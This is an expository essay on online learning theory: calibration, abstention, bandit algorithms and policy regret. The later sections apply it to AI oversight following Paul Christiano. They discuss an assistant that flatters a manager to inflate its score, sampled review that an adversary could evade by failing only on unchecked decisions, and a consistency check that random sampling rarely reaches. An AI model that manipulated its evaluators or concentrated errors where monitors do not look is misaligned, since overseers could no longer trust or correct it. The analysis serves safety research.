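No deterministic forecaster can keep the calibration error low on every sequence. An adversary can work out the next forecast, make it rain if the forecast is below 50 per cent, and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then at least half a unit away from the outcome. Days with the same forecast also have the same outcome, so the discrepancies can't cancel, and the calibration error over T days is at least T/2. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, credit this result to Oakes (1985) and Dawid (1985).

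The adversary has to know which side of 50 per cent the forecast will fall on, and it can't if the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 49 and 51 per cent. Foster and Vohra showed in 1998 that a randomised forecaster can keep its expected calibration error over T rounds to order T^(2/3) against any adversary. Zhang (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound*, explains where the exponent comes from. If the forecaster uses only m different values, rounding to them adds about T/m to the total error, and the errors that build up at the separate values add about √(mT). The two are equal when m is T^(1/3). Over a million rounds, that means 100 different forecasts and a total error of roughly 10,000, or one percentage point per round.

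There is also a simple proof, which Zhang attributes to Sergiu Hart, that such a forecaster exists. If the forecaster knew the probability with which the adversary would choose rain, it could announce that probability. The minimax theorem of game theory then implies that some randomised strategy does as well without this knowledge. The proof doesn't provide a practical way to compute the strategy.

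### Defensive forecasting

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proposed a more direct method in 2005, which they called defensive forecasting. The forecaster chooses each probability so that neither possible outcome can make its accumulated errors much worse. Perdomo and Recht present a version for calibration:

1. For any candidate forecast p, add up the past errors (outcome minus forecast), giving more weight to rounds in which the forecast was close to p. Call the sum S(p).
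2. If S(1) is zero or positive, forecast 1.
3. Otherwise, if S(0) is zero or negative, forecast 0.
4. Otherwise, S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, so it equals zero somewhere in between. Find such a point by binary search and forecast it.

If it has rained too often on days with forecasts near 30 per cent, S(0.3) tends to be positive, and the search moves on to higher values. Whichever step applies, the product of S(p) and the new error is never positive. The new error therefore never points in the same direction as the accumulated errors, and the square of their combined size grows by at most a constant per round. After T rounds, the combined size is at most of order √T. The argument doesn't depend on predicting the weather, and it works even if the adversary sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.

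The method is deterministic, so it can't achieve low calibration error in the usual sense. It does achieve low smooth calibration error, which treats forecasts of 50.0 and 50.1 per cent as almost the same. Against the adversary that always contradicts the forecast, the forecasts would end up close to 50 per cent, some slightly above and some slightly below. The usual measure counts these two groups separately, and each group is wrong every time, whereas in the smooth measure the errors of the two groups nearly cancel.

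Qiao and Zheng (2024), in *On the Distance from Calibration in Sequential Prediction*, study another lenient measure, the calibration distance, which is the smallest total change to the forecasts that would make them perfectly calibrated. *An Elementary Predictor Obtaining 2√T + 1 Distance to Calibration* (2024) gives a simple deterministic algorithm whose calibration distance over T rounds is at most 2√T + 1. Over 10,000 rounds the bound is 201, so changing the forecasts by an average of about two percentage points would be enough to calibrate them perfectly.

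### How low the calibration error can go

For the usual measure, no one improved on the exponent of 2/3 for more than two decades. Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, proved that a smaller exponent is possible but didn't give its value. They also proved that an adversary that fixes the whole sequence in advance can force an error of order T^0.54389. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit improvement.

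| Measure | Growth an adversary can force | Growth some forecaster guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | T^0.54389 (Dagan and colleagues) | T^0.662942288 (Dai and Fishelson) |
| Smooth calibration error and calibration distance | √T (Ji and Gu) | √T (Qiao and Zheng) |

Ignoring constants, Dai and Fishelson's exponent lowers the guarantee over a million rounds from 10,000 to about 9,500, while the lower bound is about 1,800. Their proof uses the minimax theorem and doesn't yield a fast algorithm. Zhang's forecaster also improves on the exponent 2/3, by an unspecified amount, and runs in polynomial time. But its running time grows like T^3.5 log T, or about 10¹⁵ steps for 10,000 rounds, so the older methods remain the practical choice.

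The second row of the table took a long time to settle because fair coin tosses aren't enough to force an error of √T. If a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, the number of rainy days typically differs from T/2 by about √T, but Qiao and Zheng found that a forecaster can largely compensate by moving its forecasts slightly above or below 50 per cent to offset earlier discrepancies. Ji and Gu's adversary counters this by making further rain more likely when there has been more rain than forecast. To correct the surplus, the forecaster then has to announce a probability even further above one half, and those forecasts become miscalibrated. If the surplus or deficit still reaches √T/3, the adversary repeats the same outcome until the end so that the forecaster can't reduce it.

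### What calibration leaves open

Dagan and colleagues compare two forecasters over a period when it rains every day in the first half and never in the second. One forecasts a 100 per cent chance of rain every day in the first half and 0 per cent after that. The other forecasts 50 per cent every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first forecaster helps someone decide whether to carry an umbrella.

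The second forecaster, like the learner that gives a range containing every number, meets its guarantee by providing very little information. A user who checks only the guarantee can't tell either one from a well-informed forecaster. A designer can require low regret as well. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting can pursue several goals at once if S(p) includes a term for each. They give a version that is smoothly calibrated and has low regret, measured by the Brier score, relative to a class of linear predictors. If a linear rule could have predicted the dry half, always forecasting 50 per cent would no longer meet the combined guarantee. If no rule in the class predicts well, the guarantee still allows forecasts that are calibrated but uninformative.

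### Learners that know what they know

Some users would rather have no answer than a wrong one. In 2008 Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced "knows what it knows" learning, in which a learner may answer "I don't know" but must never be wrong. After abstaining, the learner sees the correct label.

Suppose that one of N experts never makes a mistake. In each round, the learner considers only the experts that have made no mistakes so far. If they all agree, it gives their answer, which must be right because the perfect expert is among them. If they disagree, it abstains, and the label then eliminates at least one of them. The learner therefore never makes a mistake, and it abstains at most N − 1 times.

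An adversary can force all N − 1 abstentions by repeatedly presenting an input on which one expert disagrees with the rest, then declaring that expert wrong. With 1,000 experts, the learner may abstain 999 times, while the halving algorithm errs at most 9 times because each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining experts. With a billion experts, the bounds are almost a billion abstentions and 29 mistakes.

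Allowing even one mistake greatly reduces the number of abstentions. With 1,000 experts, suppose the learner answers with the majority whenever fewer than 32 experts disagree with it, and abstains otherwise. Each abstention eliminates at least 32 experts, so the learner abstains at most 30 times under this rule. If the majority is ever wrong, at most 31 experts remain. The learner can then answer only when all remaining experts agree, which adds at most 30 abstentions. In total, it makes at most one mistake and abstains at most 60 times.

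Abstaining also helps the engineer who predicts whether beams will break. The engineer can answer "hold" for any load no heavier than one that a beam has already held, "break" for any load no lighter than one that has broken a beam, and "I don't know" in between. An adversary running a binary search can make the engineer abstain in all 1,000 rounds, but can't cause an error. If the loads are drawn at random from one distribution, the engineer is expected to abstain at most about 14 times in 1,000 rounds.

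The guarantee of no errors holds only if at least one expert is always right. If every expert is sometimes wrong, those that have made no mistakes so far may agree on a wrong answer, and the learner will give it without hedging.

### Abstaining when no expert is perfect

*Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) drops the assumption of a perfect expert and accepts a small share of wrong answers. A language model drafts an answer to each question, and a score measures the system's confidence in it. The learner picks a threshold and shows the answer only if the score reaches it. The user responds to a shown answer with a thumbs up or down. The learner aims to keep the share of shown answers that are wrong to at most α, even if an adversary chooses the questions and correct answers in response to the learner's earlier behaviour.

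Their main idea is to choose the losses so that a regret bound becomes a bound on errors. Take α = 10 per cent and 10,000 questions. Up to a scaling factor, a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and an abstention costs 0.11, of which 0.01 is there to discourage needless silence. One of the thresholds is so high that the learner never answers, and it costs exactly 0.11 per question on every sequence. A learner whose regret is at most R therefore pays at most 0.11 × 10,000 + R. Its own abstentions already account for 0.11 each, which leaves

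wrong answers ≤ 0.11 × (questions answered) + R.

Low regret turns into an absolute guarantee here because the class contains an expert whose loss is known before the game starts.

The learner gets no feedback on answers it withholds. Lee and colleagues partly make up for this by using the order of the thresholds. If the learner shows an answer and gets a thumbs down, every threshold at or below the confidence score would have led to the same result. If it abstains, every threshold above the score would also have led it to abstain. Using this, they reduce the regret from order √(TN ln N) for N thresholds to order √(T ln N), the same order as if the learner saw every loss. With 1,000 thresholds, that is about 32 times smaller.

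The guarantee is weaker for a learner that seldom answers, because the same R is divided by fewer answers. If the constant hidden in the regret bound is 1, R is about 265 for 1,000 thresholds and 10,000 questions. A learner that answers every question then has an error rate of at most 13.7 per cent, while one that answers only 1,000 may have an error rate of up to 37.5 per cent. The guarantee also depends on accurate user feedback, since a wrong answer that gets a thumbs up counts as right. Lee and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5.4 and LLaMA 3.1 on trivia questions, search questions and simulated conversations, and report that it kept the error rate under control without abstaining too often.

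Yang, Kim and Park (2026), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization*, apply the same approach to sets of possible answers. Their learner finds out the true label only if that label was in its set. Similarly, a doctor testing for a list of possible diagnoses may be able to confirm one that is on the list, but otherwise learn only that the answer was something else.

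The published bound on the excess error rate can't show that the excess is small, because one of its remainder terms, written out in full, equals the excess itself. The evidence that this term shrinks comes from experiments. A comparison with the learner that always lists every label is more conclusive. For a target error rate of 10 per cent, the loss is 0.91 for a miss and 0.19 for a hit, apart from adjustments for the size of the set that vanish as T grows. Listing every label gives a loss of 0.19 in every round, so each miss adds 0.72 to the learner's regret. The error rate is therefore at most the regret per round divided by 0.72, plus a vanishing term.

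By the same calculation, if the regret per round goes to zero, the error rate also goes to zero, not to 10 per cent, and reaching such a low error rate may require very large sets. In the experiments, which were of limited length, the error rate came close to the target, and the sets were about as small as those of an earlier method that always sees the true label.

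## When the learner's actions change what happens next

A doctor who gives a patient one of ten treatments sees how that treatment works but not how the other nine would have worked. Theorists call this bandit feedback, after "one-armed bandit", slang for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of slot machines likewise sees only the payout of the one they play. Hedge can't run on such feedback because its update uses the loss of every expert in every round.

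### Estimating the losses nobody saw

The usual remedy is to fill in the missing losses with estimates. Let the experts be the K available actions, and suppose the learner takes action i with probability pᵢ. If it takes action i and observes a loss of ℓᵢ, it records ℓᵢ/pᵢ for that action and 0 for all the others. An action with a loss of 0.6 and a probability of 0.1 gets an estimate of 6 in about one round in ten and 0 in the rest, which averages to the true loss of 0.6. These importance-weighted estimates are right on average for every action, although a single estimate can be far off.

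Running Hedge on these estimates gives the algorithm Exp3, short for "exponential weights for exploration and exploitation". *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) proves that, with a suitable learning rate, Exp3's expected regret against an oblivious adversary is at most √(2TK ln K).

The proof resembles the one for Hedge, but the term that grows with the learning rate depends on the squares of the estimates. The square for action i is at most 1/pᵢ² and is nonzero only with probability pᵢ, so it averages at most 1/pᵢ. The proof weights each square by the probability of the action, which cancels the 1/pᵢ and leaves at most 1 per action, or K in total per round, compared with at most 1 under full feedback. The bound is therefore (ln K)/η + ηKT/2. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* calls the cancellation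 "the bandit magic", because the estimates for rare actions vary enormously but add little to the bound.

With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, Exp3's regret bound is about 679 and Hedge's is about 107. Exp3's bound is larger by a factor of √10, or about 3.2, because of limited feedback, and by another factor of 2 because of a looser inequality in the proof. With 1,000 actions, Hedge's bound is only 186, but Exp3's is about 11,750, which guarantees nothing because it exceeds the number of rounds.

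No algorithm can avoid the dependence on K. With ten actions and 10,000 rounds, the learner tries at least one action no more than 1,000 times. If that action fails about half the time, its observed failure rate typically varies by about 1.6 percentage points by chance. The learner can easily overlook an action that is better by that much, which adds about 160 to its regret over the game. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi make this argument precise and show that every learner's worst-case regret is at least √(TK)/20. A later algorithm, Tsallis-INF, achieves regret of order √(TK), so only the constant factor remains open.

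The bound of 679 applies to Exp3's regret averaged over its random choices, and the regret in a single run can be much higher. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's result that actual regret stays close to expected regret doesn't cover Exp3, because it requires the learner's probabilities to depend only on past outcomes, and Exp3's also depend on which actions it drew. If an action's probability has fallen to 1 in 10,000, drawing it once can add 10,000 to its estimated loss. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi therefore analyse a variant that keeps a minimum probability on every action and biases the estimates in the actions' favour. For ten actions and 10,000 rounds, they guarantee with probability 99 per cent that the variant's regret is at most about 4,280, which is more than six times the bound on Exp3's average regret.

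### What it costs to try things out

In *Online guarantees and AI control*, an Arbital essay on AI safety, the AI researcher Paul Christiano says that regret is logarithmic in the size of the comparison class if the learner can evaluate an option without using it, but typically linear if the learner might not recognise a good option until it tries it.

Suppose one key out of 1,000 opens a door, and the learner tries one key per round. Each failed attempt adds 1 to its loss. If the learner were told after each round which key works, it would fail at most once. If it learns only whether the key it tried works, it fails about 500 times on average before finding the right one.

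Exp3's bound is consistent with Christiano, even though it grows only with √K, ignoring the logarithm. The bound also contains √T, and √(TK) is at least K whenever there are at least as many rounds as actions. The number of rounds needed to get the bound per round below a fixed level also grows roughly in proportion to K. For a tenth of a point per round, it takes about 4,600 rounds with ten actions and about 1.4 million with a thousand.

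Christiano adds that there are intermediate cases. One example is the algorithm Exp4, which handles N experts who each recommend one of K actions. When a doctor tries a treatment, the result is evidence about every expert who recommended it, so the regret bound over T rounds is √(2TK ln N). For a billion experts, ten treatments and 10,000 patients, this is about 2,040. The class of experts can be very large as long as they choose from a short list of actions. If the actions are whole computer programs, two experts will rarely recommend the same one, and testing one expert reveals little about the others.

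### A trap that causes no regret

Under bandit feedback, the learner's choice affects what it sees. In many problems the choice also affects later losses.

Suppose a learner chooses between two doors in each of 1,000 rounds. In the first round, the loss is 0 for either door. If the learner chooses the left door first, its loss is 1 in every later round, whichever door it then chooses. If it chooses the right door first, its loss is 0 in every later round. The learner doesn't know in advance which first choice leads to which losses.

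| First choice | Learner's loss | Loss of the better door on the same sequence | Standard regret | Loss from always choosing right | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 999 | 999 | 0 | 0 | 999 |
| Right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After a wrong first choice, both doors give the same loss in every round, so neither would have done better on the losses that actually occurred. The learner therefore has no standard regret, even though its total loss is almost as large as it could be.

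Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari use a trap of this kind in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* to argue for policy regret. They write the loss in round t as fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ), a function of all the actions so far. The two measures are then

standard regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁, y)

policy regret = Σ fₜ(x₁, …, xₜ) − min over y of Σ fₜ(y, …, y).

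The first formula replaces only the learner's current action with the alternative action y and keeps the history unchanged. The second replaces every action from the first round on with y, and the losses change accordingly. If the adversary is oblivious, the history has no effect on the losses, so the two formulas agree.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret in the door game. An adversary that knows the algorithm can put the trap behind the door that the learner is more likely to choose first, so the expected policy regret is at least (T − 1)/2. Full feedback doesn't help, because both doors have zero loss in the first round and equal losses in every later one. With ten doors, the adversary can put traps behind every door except the one the learner is least likely to choose first, which raises the expected policy regret to at least 899 over 1,000 rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari proved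 more generally that for every learner there is an adaptive adversary that makes policy regret grow in proportion to T.

Other papers prove regret bounds of order √T for variants of Exp3 against adaptive adversaries. These bounds do not contradict this theorem because they concern standard regret, as Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013) point out in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*. In the door game, such a bound holds even for a learner that chooses the left door.

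An adversary can also force linear policy regret without an irreversible first move. Suppose it computes Exp3's current probabilities and sets each action's loss equal to its probability. With two actions, Exp3 drifts towards fifty-fifty and loses about half a point per round. A player that always took the first action would lose very little, because each loss would lower the probability the adversary computes for that action, and therefore the action's next loss.

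A learner can reduce its standard regret by doing damage. Arora, Dekel and Tewari note that regret falls when the learner lowers its own loss or raises the losses of the alternatives. For example, a factory operator who runs a machine until it breaks incurs no further standard regret, since every setting of a broken machine produces nothing.

### Low regret of one kind and high regret of the other

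The door game shows that standard regret can be low while policy regret is high. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether, conversely, low policy regret implies low standard regret, and the prisoner's dilemma shows that it doesn't.

In each round, two players independently choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each loses 1/3. If both defect, each loses 2/3. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the cooperator loses 1. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the learner's previous move.

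Over 1,000 rounds, a learner that always cooperates loses about 333 and one that always defects loses 666, so always cooperating has zero policy regret. But in any single round, defecting loses 1/3 less than cooperating, whatever the opponent does, so the learner that always cooperates has a standard regret of about 333. Always defecting has zero standard regret and a policy regret of about 333.

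Against this opponent, the learner's standard regret is one third of the number of times it cooperates. The learner has to defect in nearly every round to make its standard regret sublinear, but its policy regret then approaches T/3. A designer who wants the learner to keep cooperating must give up low standard regret.

Standard regret still has a use in game theory. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi explain that it has the same structure as an equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy if the others don't react. Mutual defection is the equilibrium of a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Standard regret may be the right notion for predicting where self-interested players will end up, but it is a poor measure of how much a learner has lost against an opponent that reacts.

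### Adversaries that forget

The opponent in the prisoner's dilemma is easier to handle than the trap because it remembers only one move. An adversary has memory m if the losses it assigns depend only on the learner's current action and the m actions before it. Examples include a drug whose effects last five days and a website redesign that irritates visitors for a week.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari show how to adapt an ordinary bandit algorithm to such an adversary. The learner repeats each action for a block of τ rounds and then gives the algorithm a single number, the average loss in the block. Only the first m rounds of a block still reflect what the learner did before. If R(J) bounds the original algorithm's standard regret over J rounds, the policy regret is at most

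τR(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks leave the algorithm with fewer decisions to learn from, so the first term rises with τ. The second term comes from the rounds that earlier actions affect, and it falls as τ grows. For Exp3, the two terms balance when τ is of order T^(1/3), which gives policy regret of order T^(2/3).

Against the copying opponent, the learner would use blocks of about 47 rounds in a game of a million. The bound on its policy regret is then about 42,700, or 4 per cent of the rounds, whereas constant defection has a policy regret of about 333,000. The bound grows with the adversary's memory. If the adversary remembers ten moves, the same block length gives a bound of about 234,000. A designer who knows the memory length can reduce the bound to about 87,000 by lengthening the blocks to about 345 rounds.

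Switching costs are a simple special case. The adversary is oblivious, but the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 each time it changes its action, much like the cost to a factory of reconfiguring a production line. With full feedback, regret of order √T is still possible. With bandit feedback, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that an adversary can force regret of order T^(2/3).

The adversary makes the losses of two actions rise and fall together at random, by about 1 per round, and keeps one action's loss slightly lower. In a game of a million rounds, the difference is 0.01 per round. A learner that stays with one action sees only the shared fluctuations and can't tell whether it has the better one. Each switch gives it one noisy comparison, and detecting a difference of 0.01 takes about 10,000 switches, which add about 10,000 to its total loss. A learner that never switches has an even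 chance of holding the worse action throughout, which adds 5,000 on average. Both amounts are of order T^(2/3), where T is the number of rounds.

A random walk of a million steps drifts about 1,000 units from its start, so this proof needed losses far outside the usual range from 0 to 1. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (Dekel, Ding and colleagues, 2013) solved this by connecting the steps of the walk differently. To find the shared loss in round 180, the adversary writes 180 in binary and changes the last 1 to 0, which gives 176. It then adds a small random step to the shared loss of round 176. In a game of a million rounds, every shared loss is the sum of at most 20 such steps, so it seldom drifts far, and staying with one action still reveals little. This established the T^(2/3) rate for losses in the usual range, apart from logarithmic factors.

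Gan (2026), in *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs*, reports a proof of the exact rate, which is lower than T^(2/3) by a factor of order (log T)^(2/3) for a fixed number of actions. Playing one action throughout each block is therefore not optimal. Gan's learner changes actions at random moments within a block and gives more weight to the losses just before and after a change, when the shared fluctuations interfere least. For two actions and a million rounds, the factor is about 5.6, but the theorem doesn't specify the constants, so the reduction in an actual game could be smaller or zero.

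The table shows how fast the best achievable policy regret grows, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of actions.

| Adversary | Full feedback | Bandit feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | √T | √T |
| Oblivious, with switching costs | √T | T^(2/3) |
| Memory of two or more earlier actions | T^(2/3) | T^(2/3) |
| Unlimited memory | T | T |

The full-feedback entry in the third row comes from Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, whose proof again lets the losses drift outside the usual range. An adversary that remembers two actions can assign the loss for each action one round late. All current actions then have the same loss, so even full feedback reveals only the loss of the action the learner took in the previous round, as bandit feedback would.

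### Resets and ways back

Reinforcement learning studies agents whose actions change the situation they face next. The 2025 textbook compares treating different patients, where one patient's treatment doesn't change the next patient's condition, with treating the same patient repeatedly, where the treatments affect one another. Researchers have proved sublinear regret for reinforcement learning agents, but this requires ruling out traps.

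According to Plaut and colleagues, most of this work relies on one of two assumptions. The first is that the learner returns to a starting state at regular intervals. If the door game restarts every 100 rounds, a learner that picks the left door loses 99 points before the restart and picks the right door from then on. Over 10,000 rounds it loses 99 points in total, compared with 9,999 without restarts.

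The other assumption is that no action has irreversible effects. A common formal version requires that the agent be able to get from every state to every other state. The room behind the left door must then have an exit, although the agent may have to search for it. The assumption helps less when the way back is longer. A fixed return time becomes negligible as T grows, but if getting out takes 5,000 rounds, an agent in a 10,000-round game has little time left to use what it learned.

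Limited memory has the same effect in the results on policy regret, because a mistake stops influencing the adversary after m rounds. Arora, Dekel and Tewari make this comparison, citing Ryabko and Hutter's 2008 result that learning is possible in the long run in environments that allow rapid recovery from mistakes. One could apply reinforcement learning directly by treating each remembered history as a state, but ten actions and a memory of five rounds already give 100,000 states.

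Both assumptions are reasonable for board games and simulators. Plaut and colleagues argue that a sufficiently general agent will still meet unfamiliar situations after deployment, when nothing guarantees a reset. Without either assumption, the agent needs another source of information about which doors to avoid, such as a mentor.

### An agent that influences its own score

An action can also change the standard by which someone judges it. Christiano considers an agent that receives an input, chooses an output, and is then told a function that scores every possible output. Its payoff is the score of the output it chose. The function may come from a human user, whose judgement the output has already affected.

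He distinguishes two ways for the agent to choose an output. It can predict the scoring function f, treat it as given, and pick the output with the highest expected score. Or it can predict what f would be for each possible output and compare the resulting scores. The first method's regret guarantee compares the agent with the best algorithm in the class on any fixed sequence of inputs and scoring functions. The second method's guarantee makes the same comparison on any fixed sequence of inputs and mappings from outputs to scoring functions, so it accounts for how a different output would have changed f.

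Suppose an assistant can send a manager either a plain report or a flattering one, and flattery makes the manager more generous towards everything.

| Report sent | Score the manager would give the plain report | Score the manager would give the flattering report |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Flattering | 0.95 | 0.90 |

An agent that treats f as given compares scores within a row. The plain report scores higher in both rows, so the agent sends it. An agent that considers its influence on f compares 0.70 for the plain report with 0.90 for the flattering one, so it sends the flattering one.

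Christiano thinks that guarantees of the first kind are more useful for controlling AI systems, and the example suggests why, since an agent that treats f as given gains nothing by softening the manager's standards. He also says they are typically easier to obtain. One reason is that when f is given, seeing it reveals the score of every output, as in Hedge's setting. When f depends on the output, the agent sees only the function that its choice produced, so it gets only bandit feedback.

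But the first kind doesn't always prevent manipulation. Suppose flattery also changed the manager's taste, so that the second row became 0.60 and 0.90. An agent that expected to send the plain report would predict the first row and send the plain report, while one that expected to flatter would predict the second row and flatter. Each would choose the best output for the f that followed, so both would satisfy the guarantee.

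Both guarantees also leave out the effect of an output on later rounds, because they hold the rest of the sequence fixed. An agent that chose the left door in the first round of the door game would satisfy both.

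## What a regret bound promises about a deployed system

Christiano arrived at regret bounds through claims of the form "if we had an AI that could do X well, we could build an AI that does Y well". To study such a claim before anyone has built the AI that does X, researchers need a precise definition of "well". In the Arbital essay on online guarantees, he takes X to be prediction and proposes that a system predicts well if, on any sequence, its total performance is close to that of the best fixed predictor in a comparison class.

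How much a regret bound guarantees depends on the class of strategies the system is compared with. If the class contains every strategy a living human could carry out, a system with low regret predicts at least about as well as any human, but if it contains only linear classifiers, the guarantee is much weaker. The class can also include methods that learn as they go. Suppose a classifier sees billions of images but gets correct labels for only a few thousand. Humans would learn from the unlabelled images too, so to match their predictions the system has to make equally good use of those images.

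### Why Christiano prefers an online guarantee

A batch guarantee covers new cases from the same distribution as the training data. Christiano thinks such a guarantee is more or less impossible to use rigorously in realistic situations, because data that arrive after training normally come from a different distribution. If a bank trains a fraud detector on spring transactions and fraudsters change their methods in the summer, the batch guarantee no longer applies, but an online guarantee still applies because it holds for every sequence of transactions.

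Christiano also considers an online guarantee almost as easy to obtain as a batch guarantee, which is too optimistic for many infinite classes. The engineer who tests beams makes few mistakes when the loads are independent draws, but can be wrong in every round when an adversary chooses them. Christiano concedes that online guarantees are crude and don't describe performance very well, even for algorithms designed to have them.

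### What the promise needs after release

A regret bound limits a deployed system's errors only if the system keeps receiving feedback and updating on it, and some expert in the class does well on the cases that come up.

In Arbital's *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano argues that developers can never declare the learning finished, because some features of the real world won't appear in the training data. An online learner can go for years without learning such a feature, and this does no harm until the feature matters. The bound then limits how many mistakes the learner makes while learning it.

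An online mistake bound doesn't cover a frozen model. Suppose one of 1,000 rules for detecting spam never errs. A filter that keeps running the halving algorithm on these rules makes at most 9 mistakes, however long it operates. If the developers train it for a month and then release a fixed copy, the copy uses whichever rules remained at the end of the month. A spammer who finds a message that most of those rules let through can send it a million times, and the copy will make a million mistakes because it doesn't learn from user complaints. Christiano notes that strong assumptions about the training data might justify some guarantee for a frozen model.

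The need for a good expert is hardest to meet when nobody can check the answers. Suppose developers train a system on questions that people can answer and then use it for questions that they can't. One expert gives the true answer, and another gives the answer that a human would believe. If people answered all the training questions correctly, the two experts will have identical records, as Yudkowsky's did. When they later disagree, the learner gets either no feedback or human feedback that favours the wrong one. Christiano is therefore sceptical of safety proposals that rely on this kind of generalisation. Unlabelled data can reduce the feedback a learner needs, but he stresses that this is quite different from needing none.

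### Checking one decision in a hundred

People can't review every decision of a busy system. In a scheme Christiano calls counterfactual oversight, they review a random sample, and the system learns from those reviews. If they review 1 per cent of decisions, a system with a bad habit makes on average 99 unreviewed bad decisions before one is reviewed and receives negative feedback. Each mistake in the bound therefore corresponds to about 100 bad decisions, and a bound of ten mistakes allows about 1,000.

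Reviewing only a sample of decisions raises a bound less if the bound grows with √T. With 1,000 experts and 10,000 decisions, Hedge's regret bound is about 186 under full feedback. If reviewers sample 1 per cent of the decisions, Hedge learns from about 100, on which its regret is at most about 19. Scaling this up by 100 gives a bound of about 1,860 for all the decisions, which is ten times the original bound but still nearly a fifth of the number of decisions.

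Both calculations require that nobody can predict which decisions the reviewers will pick. If the adversary knew, it could make the learner fail only on the decisions they skip. The reviewers must also recognise bad decisions, because a bad decision that earns a good score isn't counted as an error.

### Counting primes

Random checks can miss a wrong belief for much longer than 100 decisions. Christiano's example is a flaw in a training scheme that he had proposed himself. An overseer asks a system whether the number of primes between 1 and 8,000 is even or odd, and checks the answer without counting them:

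1. The system answers the same question for the numbers from 1 to 4,000 and for those from 4,001 to 8,000.
2. The original answer gets a good score if it is consistent with the two new ones.
3. The overseer picks one of the two halves at random and repeats the process on it.
4. After about 13 halvings, only one number remains. The system states whether it is prime, and the overseer checks this by hand.

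If the system never makes an error that any of these checks could catch, all its answers are correct. It is right about single numbers, so it must also be right about pairs, and so on up to 8,000.

Suppose the system misclassifies 1 as prime but classifies every other number correctly. There are 1,007 primes up to 8,000, of which 550 are in the lower half and 457 in the upper half. The system counts 1,008, 551 and 457, so it answers "even", "odd" and "odd". Two odd numbers add up to an even number, so the answers are consistent and earn a good score, although the first two are wrong. The same happens for every range that starts at 1. Only the final check on the number 1 can expose the error, and the random halving ends there about once in 8,000 runs.

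The system therefore gives about 8,000 wrong final answers, on average, before its first correction. After 5,500 runs, there is still about an even chance that nobody has noticed the error. Under a mistake bound, all of these wrong answers would count as one mistake. In general, if a check reaches the error with probability q, one counted mistake corresponds to about 1/q bad decisions.

Christiano considers this a real defect in the scheme, because everything that matters may happen in a small part of the tree that random checks seldom reach. He wants a way to direct the checks towards the cases most likely to be surprising. In principle, a system could make its errors only on the most important decisions. He also concludes that designers should build systems that can tolerate a few errors in the worst places. The alternatives are to abandon supervised learning, which works too well to give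 up, or to understand it well enough to control when its errors occur, which he doubts is possible.

### Do neural networks have regret bounds?

Most current AI systems are neural networks trained by gradient descent. The regret bound for online gradient descent assumes that the loss is convex, which roughly means that its graph is shaped like a single bowl. The loss of a deep network isn't convex in the network's parameters.

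Christiano nevertheless thinks that these networks behave as if they had a regret bound. In an online discussion, Yudkowsky predicted that they would keep strange flaws on inputs that look ordinary. Christiano replied that a network may do badly on a new kind of data, but its developers can then retrain it on that data and repeat the process. He considered all the evidence so far consistent with a regret bound in practice.

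Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, pressed Christiano on what a regret bound would achieve. Dai suggested that if developers used up nearly all the allowed regret during training, little would be left for deployment. Christiano answered that this was infeasible because developers would need to know the exact bound and find every mistake the model could make. Dai then pointed out that if a model's regret is 1,000 below the bound, its next 1,000 answers can all be wrong without violating it. Christiano agreed, but he planned to use the bound for testing whether another model is safe, and he could run that test more than 1,000 times.

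Dai's last objection was that a system might incur its remaining regret after release, when human feedback could be far too slow if it thinks much faster than people. Christiano accepted this too, and added that it applies to any machine learning system. He hoped to limit human input to very simple questions, or to eliminate it. He put the chance of this at 50 per cent or more if his broader training method works at all. Dai's objection seems to me more important for deployment, since a bound on total errors doesn't help much if the corrections arrive too late.

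The evidence since then is mixed. Theorists have proved regret bounds for gradient methods on deep networks, but the bounds depend on the network's width and on a measure of its expressive power. In *Online Learning of Neural Networks*, Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel study networks whose neurons output only a sign. They prove that a learner can have a finite mistake bound if every neuron in the first hidden layer classifies all inputs with some minimum margin, so that no input comes arbitrarily close to a neuron's dividing line. In some cases this condition is also necessary. A margin would help in the beam example because the adversary's binary search would have to stop after about six mistakes if no load ever came within 0.01 of the beams' strength.

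This result describes what the best learner could do. Gradient descent can't train these networks directly, because a small change in a parameter usually leaves a neuron's sign unchanged, so the gradient is usually zero.

Experiments on continual learning count against Christiano's view. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) cites work by Dohare and colleagues (2024) and others on "loss of plasticity", in which deep networks gradually become worse at learning from new data. Such a network could have high regret compared with an expert that starts afresh whenever the task changes, but low regret compared with the best network with fixed parameters, because that network may also do badly when the tasks keep changing.

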